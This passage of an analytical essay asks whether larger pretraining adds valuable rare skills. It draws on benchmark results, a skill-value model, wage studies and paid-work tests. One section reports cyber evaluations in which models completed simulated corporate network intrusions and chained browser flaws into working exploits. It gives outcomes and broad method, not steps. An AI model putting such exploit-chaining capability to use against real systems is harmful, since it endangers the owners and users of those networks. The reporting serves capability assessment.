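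Mythos Preview also improved on GraphWalks, a test in which the model must trace connections through a network of random codes that fills a very long prompt. On the version with the longest prompts, the score rose from 38.7 to 80.0 percent. The task requires no factual knowledge, so this gain cannot come from learning more rare facts.

Anthropic's results are weaker evidence that the model recalls more obscure facts. Mythos Preview scored highest of the Claude models on three factual tests, but the score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so the model could also have raised it by answering more cautiously.

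### Mathematics and research

The mathematics score comes from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high school students write full proofs for six problems. It took place in March, after the model's training data cutoff, so the model cannot have memorized the solutions. Three AI models graded each proof, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

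Olympiad problems are hard in the sense used here because the solver has to link several ideas, but they are not research, since the people who set them already know a solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent on the same contest, so the ability to solve such problems was not unique to Mythos Preview, although GPT-5.4 scored much lower on several programming tests.

An outside group tested research ability more directly with an unpublished machine-learning task. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement those insights. Mythos Preview was still poor at judging its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers also said the task was unusually well suited to automation because it gave fast, clear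 feedback.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports the closest thing to a result in research mathematics. It describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing, so the result reflects long thinking time as well as the model's ability.

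### Long chains of common steps

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes two kinds of test it ran in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, models had to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

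The second kind was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulated attack, on a network that controls industrial equipment.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the success rate per step would only have to rise from 96.3 to 98.4 percent to go from three successes to six. With ten attempts each, some of the difference could also be luck.

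These skills appear to be deep rather than rare. According to Anthropic, simulations of this kind contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The hard part is linking dozens of steps, each of which depends on the last. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about attacks on individual programs. They were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into small building blocks and combine the blocks into a complete attack.

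In a test on an old version of Firefox, Mythos Preview used four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Anthropic's engineers had removed some of the browser's defenses, which made the task easier for both models.

Anthropic attributes the model's strength in security to its general ability to understand and modify software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that the company did not train it on security tasks. If so, the model combined common skills into an uncommon one, as Arora and Goyal's theory allows. But ordinary web text includes many security reports and worked examples of attacks, so the model had probably seen examples of most of the component skills.

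### Who notices a better model

Many people see little difference when a company releases a model with more pretraining. Michaud's explanation is that everyday requests, such as drafting an email or explaining a news story, draw on common skills that earlier models had already learned, while the new skills are ones that any given person rarely needs. But a specialist who works all day in a narrow field may need a skill every hour even if it is rare in text as a whole.

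This does not follow from the quantization model alone. In the example based on Pythia, the last 90,000 quanta together help predict 7.7 percent of all tokens, or about 38 tokens in a 500-token answer. If people's requests were as varied as the training text, everyone would benefit from the new skills in almost every conversation. Michaud's explanation therefore also requires that everyday requests involve a much narrower range of skills than predicting web text does, which is plausible but not established by the theory.

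OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is a rough test of Michaud's account. Human testers chose between answers from the two models. They preferred GPT-4.5 on 57.0 percent of everyday requests, 56.8 percent of creative ones and 63.2 percent of professional ones, according to the labels that DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* gives for OpenAI's chart. The order fits that account, and the everyday figure is not far from 50 percent, which would mean no preference.

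It is weak support, however, because OpenAI gave no margins of error and had also changed the model's style. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 partly for its warmth and its sense of what users want. When told about a failed test, for example, GPT-4.5 offered brief sympathy, while GPT-4o produced a six-point plan. Testers may have preferred the new style even when neither model knew more than the other.

Ordinary users had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could not compare it with its predecessor. But specialists found uses for it. Anthropic had it scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects, and by the model's own estimate it found 6,202 serious flaws.

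Specialists did not always notice the improvement either. Anthropic reports that the benefits were "less clear" when its staff worked with the model interactively, and some found it too slow. They saw a much bigger difference when they gave it a goal and left it to work for hours. Early testers said this was the first time they could do that with a model.

These people had the same specialist knowledge in both situations, so the rarity of the skills does not explain the difference. The length of the task might. Suppose a new model makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 instead of one in 100:

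| Steps in the task | Success with 99% reliability per step | Success with 99.9% reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Someone who asks for five steps at a time and checks each result will hardly notice the improvement, but it can turn almost certain failure into probable success for someone who delegates 500 steps. Most everyday requests are short, so users could overlook a better model even if it had no rare new skills.

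### What changed besides size

Neither release isolates the effect of scale. GPT-4.5 comes closer, because it does not reason before answering. But OpenAI also developed new training techniques for it, including training large models on data derived from smaller models. OpenAI says these techniques made it better at understanding nuance and at conversation, so they may partly explain why testers preferred it.

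At least three things could have changed together in Mythos Preview: pretraining, later training and thinking time. Anthropic discloses only that the model had "substantial post-training" after pretraining. For most of the published scores, Anthropic used maximum reasoning effort. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its network simulations, and results were still improving at that limit. The newer version that the institute tested in May, under the same name, did better. This suggests that later training can add a lot without a new base model, though neither Shah nor the institute, in its quoted remarks, explains what Anthropic had changed.

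Anthropic combines scores from many tests into a single index. With Mythos Preview, progress on this index accelerated to between 1.9 and 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on the starting point chosen for comparison. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to particular advances by human researchers and does not mention model size. It keeps the details secret, so the advances might concern pretraining, reinforcement learning or something else.

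The timing is also inconclusive. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The two companies reached similar results within weeks of each other, which suggests the gains came from methods or resources that both had. These could include larger base models, but also more reinforcement learning.

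### Does a larger base model gain more from reinforcement learning?

The gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning may not simply be additive. OpenAI predicted that models like GPT-4.5 would be "an even stronger foundation" for reasoning, but gave no measurements to support this.

A small improvement from pretraining can bring many more problems within reach of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the difference between attempts that succeed and attempts that fail, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If a better base model solves the same problem once in 50 tries, the chance is 73 percent.

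A smaller model is cheaper to run, though, so it can make more attempts for the same money. With ten times as many attempts, the weaker model in this example would have a 47 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the larger model gains more at equal cost therefore depends on how much better its first attempts are.

The most direct comparison comes from DeepSeek, which applied reinforcement learning to its own 671-billion-parameter base model without first showing it solutions from another reasoning model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, a gain of 55 points. Similar training brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47.0 percent, so it gained at most 47 points.

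The larger model therefore gained more, but size may not be the only reason. Different companies pretrained the two models on different text, and the larger one is a mixture of experts. The comparison also covers only one year of the AIME. It supports OpenAI's prediction but doesn't show how much a tenfold increase in size helps.

If the prediction is right, critics in 2025 judged GPT-4.5 partly too soon. They compared a base model with no reasoning training to small models that had a lot of it. The useful comparison would be between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o after both received the same reasoning training.

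### Solutions that were in no training text

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 show that recent gains go beyond recalling rarer material. In October, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a faster method for a central problem in computer science. Most experts had believed that no such method existed. The solution was not in the training text, so the model must have constructed it, probably from parts that were.

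These results still do not show that larger pretraining runs were responsible, because the models sometimes also had a very large amount of thinking time. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. That equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. There is also a dispute over who deserves credit for the method.

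*New Math from OpenAI*, by Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that a later OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt, so extra thinking time does not explain everything. But mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof and reward the model for a correct one. Better pretraining is a plausible contributor too, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling quickly in the same year. To measure its contribution, a developer would have to give base models of different sizes the same reinforcement learning and thinking time, then compare how many open problems each solved.

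## Whether skills rare in text are the ones that pay

Solving a famous open problem in mathematics is extremely hard but may earn nothing, while an accountant earns a fee for preparing an ordinary tax return. Pretraining favors skills that often help to predict text, regardless of what buyers would pay for the results. The skills that a larger model adds could therefore help to predict very little text and still be worth more in total than the set added before them, if people pay enough extra for rare skills.

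### How large the premium has to be

An illustrative calculation based on the quantization model shows how much more each use of a rare skill must be worth to offset its rarity. In the model, the frequency of the skill with rank k is proportional to k^−(1+α), and results from the Pythia models suggest that α is about 0.083. Suppose also that the value of using a skill once rises with its rank as k^β. Every use is worth the same if β is zero, while at a β of 0.3, one use of the 10,000th skill is worth twice as much as one use of the 1,000th.

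Let each tranche of new skills take a model to ten times as many skills as it had before. A tranche then contains ten times as many skills as the previous one. Each skill comes up 10^(1+α) times less often, but each use is worth 10^β times as much. The new tranche is therefore worth

10 × 10^β / 10^(1+α) = 10^(β−α)

times as much as the previous one.

| β | Value of one use at ten times the rank | Value of each tranche relative to the last, α = 0.083 | The same, α = 0.348 |
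|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.083 | 1.2 times | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 2.61 | 1.42 |

With the Pythia exponent, a skill ten times further down the list has to be worth only 21 percent more per use for the new tranche to match the old one, so a small premium on rarity is enough to overturn the conclusion that later skills matter less and less. But the result is just as sensitive to α. With the exponent of 0.348 from the corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the skill has to be worth 2.2 times as much per use.

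Tranches that grow in value may still not be worth their cost. With α = 0.083, learning ten times as many skills takes about 120 times the compute, but with β = 0.3 the new tranche is worth only 1.65 times as much as the last. For value to grow as fast as compute, each use of a skill would have to be worth nearly 150 times as much as a use of a skill at one-tenth the rank. But better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost, and a developer can sell the same model to millions of customers.

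The most doubtful assumption is that each skill comes up about as often at work as in text. The web contains a lot of celebrity gossip and very little about how a particular factory schedules its repairs. The effect is the same as raising β if rare skills come up more often at work than in text, and the same as lowering it if most requests use a narrow range of common skills, as Michaud suspects of everyday use.

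The calculation also assumes that a buyer pays separately for each use of a skill, whereas clients usually pay for a finished job. By the quantization model's formulas, a model with 1,000 skills has the skill it needs 46 percent of the time, one with 10,000 skills 56 percent of the time and one with 100,000 skills 63 percent of the time. If a job requires five skills, drawn at random according to their frequency, and the client pays only if the model has all five, the three models complete 2, 5 and 10 percent of jobs. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 skills therefore adds about one and a half times as many completed jobs as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although β is zero and no skill carries a premium.

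### Rare words and wages

Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic from colliding, but guards earn a median of $36,370 a year and controllers earn $137,380 (Autor and Thompson, 2024, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*). Almost any adult could work as a crossing guard after brief instruction, while few people are qualified to control air traffic.

To measure such differences across the economy, Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, used the words in official descriptions of job tasks. People who often discuss a concept that outsiders seldom meet tend to coin a word for it, such as "elasticity" in economics. A description that needs such words probably refers to specialized work. Each word gets a score of

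10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted for how evenly it is spread across subjects. Ten points correspond to a tenfold difference in frequency. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted the scores from 100, so that rarer words counted as more expert, and averaged them over each task and then over each occupation. They also corrected some scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know.

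Across 303 US occupations, those with rarer words paid more. In 1980, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the word-rarity scale paid about 18 percent more per hour, and by 2018 this had grown to 36 percent. Controlling for education and broad occupational field, in various combinations, reduced the 2018 difference to between 13 and 19 percent. When an occupation gained expert tasks or lost simple ones over time, its wages also tended to rise relative to those of other occupations.

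This is good evidence that β is positive, but it doesn't show how large β is. A rare word is only a small part of a task description, so differences in the average understate differences in how rare the skills are. If one word in ten becomes ten times rarer, the average moves by only one point. A wage also covers a whole hour of work, in which an electrician may use one rare skill and dozens of common ones.

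The study does not separate rare skills from hard ones either. Autor and Thompson remark that elasticity is arguably a simpler concept than inflation, yet "elasticity" counts as the more expert word because laypeople meet it less often. But many occupations with specialized vocabularies also require years of training, and part of their higher pay may reward the difficulty of that training.

MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* attributes the higher pay in new kinds of work to the scarcity of the necessary expertise. Text about a new kind of work is also scarce at first, so a model trained on text would learn it late even if the work were easy.

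### The price after a machine learns the skill

High wages show what a skill is worth while few people have it, and they may fall once a machine can perform it cheaply. Autor and Thompson found this by comparing two clerical occupations. Software took over mainly the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as basic bookkeeping, whereas it took over mainly the more expert tasks of inventory clerks.

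| Occupation | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Stock and inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

The accounting clerks who remained did more of the work that required expertise, which fewer people were qualified to do. Inventory clerks no longer needed some of their expertise, so more people could do the job and it paid less, adjusted for inflation.

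If language models have the same effect, today's wages overstate what an AI company could later charge for a rare skill. Customers would get much of the benefit through lower prices. A skill that only one company's newest model has could still sell for a high price until competitors catch up. That would make skills that models learn late more profitable than those every cheap model already has.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from a few fields that can profit greatly from the best models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. The firm's GDPx test covers 11 fields, and the best model scored only 12 percent when the test came out in November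 2026.

The firm chose the fields because it considers them valuable, so the scores are not evidence that they are. The list also only partly supports the idea that skills rare in text are more valuable. There is little public text on chip design and quantitative trading, but software engineering is among the best-documented skills on the web.

### Why models fail at paid work

Two tests based on paid work suggest that when professionals rejected a model's work, a lack of rare specialist knowledge was no more common a reason than other problems. This is evidence against the idea that models mainly lack such knowledge.

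OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 mainly digital occupations with large total wages, chosen from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the October 2025 results, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 percent of the time.

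Much newer models have since replaced those tested, but the experts' reasons for rejecting work are still informative. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, including how the pages looked. This raised its success rate by 5 percentage points without adding any knowledge of law or finance. The tasks were also unlikely to expose missing specialist knowledge, because each prompt gave the full context and often came with reference files.

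*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean was 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

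When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Import AI (2026) reports that the record reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), Claude Fable 5 set that record, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent.

The evaluators' complaints in 2025 concerned basic workmanship:

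| Problem | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

An agent might deliver an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, or show a house whose shape changed between views. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when they had to look at it or listen to it. Part of the later progress came from better checking. In the 2026 tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back.

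Models' scores from the two rounds are therefore not directly comparable. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, and it attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent.

The index also records what each project cost, which allows a rough check on whether agents complete cheap work first. At launch, Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but only 1.2 percent of their total value. For each of the other five agents, too, the share of value was less than half the share of projects. This gap is weak evidence that the skills still missing were the valuable ones, because a few expensive projects account for much of the total, and even a random handful of projects would usually make up a smaller share of the value than of the projects. Manus's successes were worth about $290 each,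 more than the median project. A project can also be expensive because it takes a long time, without requiring any rare skill.

Task length does not seem to be the main obstacle, however. 新智元 reports that AI clearly tends to struggle more with programming tasks that take people longer, but that this pattern did not hold across the index.

More recent results show that ordinary office work remains difficult for models. Researchers at Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published a month later, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. By then, OpenAI's models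 had produced proofs of famous open problems, so a lack of deep reasoning probably does not explain all these failures.

Epoch AI's tasks required models to gather context, which may be the rarest kind of knowledge in text. What a manager disliked about last year's report, or which of two spreadsheets is current, matters to one office and may not be in any training set. No realistic increase in pretraining would supply this information, but a new employee can get it by asking. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index largely avoid this problem by putting the necessary information in the brief. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore expect models with high scores to be useful in practice, but they don't expect those scores to show that AI can take over whole professions.

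In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from US job descriptions. They found that AI improved mostly gradually and across a broad range of tasks. If late skills were narrow specialties, one might expect each new model to master a few tasks suddenly and leave the rest unchanged, but there was little sign of this. This pattern is compatible with the quantization model if each task draws on many small skills. In that case, the value of each new tranche of skills is spread thinly across many occupations.

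### What people use models for

Records of how people use models show current demand. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the job task they resemble. In February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of use on Claude.ai, down from 24 percent three months earlier. Most use was therefore spread over less common tasks. In about half of all jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

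Coding is nevertheless the largest single use, at 35 percent according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Code makes up a large part of many training sets and programmers are well paid, so coding is a strong counterexample to the idea that value lies mainly in skills that are rare in text. Programmers moving their work from Claude.ai to Anthropic's developer interface may also explain some of the decline in concentration.

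In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the tasks in its Claude usage data required more education than those in the economy as a whole. As use spread over the following months, the work people brought to Claude became slightly lower-paid on average. This suggests that early users were mainly people in well-paid technical jobs and that later demand came increasingly from more ordinary work.

Usage data have a serious limitation for estimating β, because people seldom ask for something they know a model cannot do. A skill that no model has learned hardly appears in the records, however much people would pay for it. The data also count every conversation equally, so a request that saves someone a minute has the same weight as one that prevents an expensive mistake.

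### Rare skills without a buyer

Much rare knowledge, such as the date of a village church's bell, has no buyer. Autor and Thompson faced a similar problem, because a rare word does not always indicate expertise. "Pernicious", for example, is uncommon but signals no particular expertise, because it appears in journalism, law and literature. They therefore also considered whether a word belongs to a particular subject.

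Even so, the measure gives high scores to some words that are merely old-fashioned, such as "mop" and "workpiece". Dental assistants score 2.1 standard deviations above the average occupation and electricians score 0.9, but dental assistants earn about 40 percent less per hour. Specialized vocabulary does not guarantee high pay, even when there is demand for the work.

In the tranche calculation, β has to describe how the average value of a skill per use changes with rank, counting the worthless skills. Suppose that at ten times the rank, only half as many skills have a buyer, but those that do are worth twice as much per use. The average value is then unchanged and β is zero. Wage data leave out skills that nobody pays for, so evidence from occupations probably overstates β for everything a model learns from text.

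Common skills also have larger markets, which the calculation already accounts for by multiplying the value of each use by the skill's frequency. Even with β at 0.3, a typical skill in the new tranche brings in only about a sixth as much in total as one in the previous tranche. The new tranche is worth more only because it contains ten times as many skills. A developer who could choose which skills to teach would therefore start with the common ones and the few rare ones with wealthy buyers. General pretraining adds all of them at once, including those without a market.

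### Expertise that nobody writes down

Some of the most valuable expertise may be missing from text altogether. A mechanic may recognize a fault by its sound, and a negotiator may sense that the other side is about to give in, without either being able to explain how. If a skill never helps to predict text, it has no rank in the quantization model, and a high β would not make scaling on text more valuable for learning it.

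The main tests of paid work leave out much of this expertise. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication with others or depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot easily put into words. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, teamwork and projects that involve dealing with the client. High scores on either test would be weak evidence that a model can do these parts of a job.

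Wage data based on written descriptions have a similar gap. Among managers and executives, occupations described in more specialized words paid slightly less, the reverse of the usual pattern. Autor and Thompson attribute this to vague descriptions of executive work, such as "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency". The descriptions could be vague because they were poorly drafted, or because much of what a good executive knows is hard to describe in any words, common or rare.

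Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that language models or robots can do tasks that take up about 80 percent of working time in the United States, though robots can do many of theirs only in limited settings. The remaining tasks, many of them done by nurses and general repair workers, depend heavily on personal contact or require physical skills that robots lack. Robots compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how much work is profitable to automate.

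A model may still learn a skill that isn't written down, either by combining skills that are or through reinforcement learning. Developers can also pay specialists to demonstrate what they know.

Examples of finished work can be cheap to buy. Mazeika and colleagues bought existing projects from freelancers for $41 on average, a small fraction of the original price, because the freelancers had already done the work and were selling only a copy. Those projects were for a test, and new training examples could cost much more. Finished work also leaves out part of the expertise behind it. An architect's floor plan shows the final decision but not the alternatives the architect rejected, or why.
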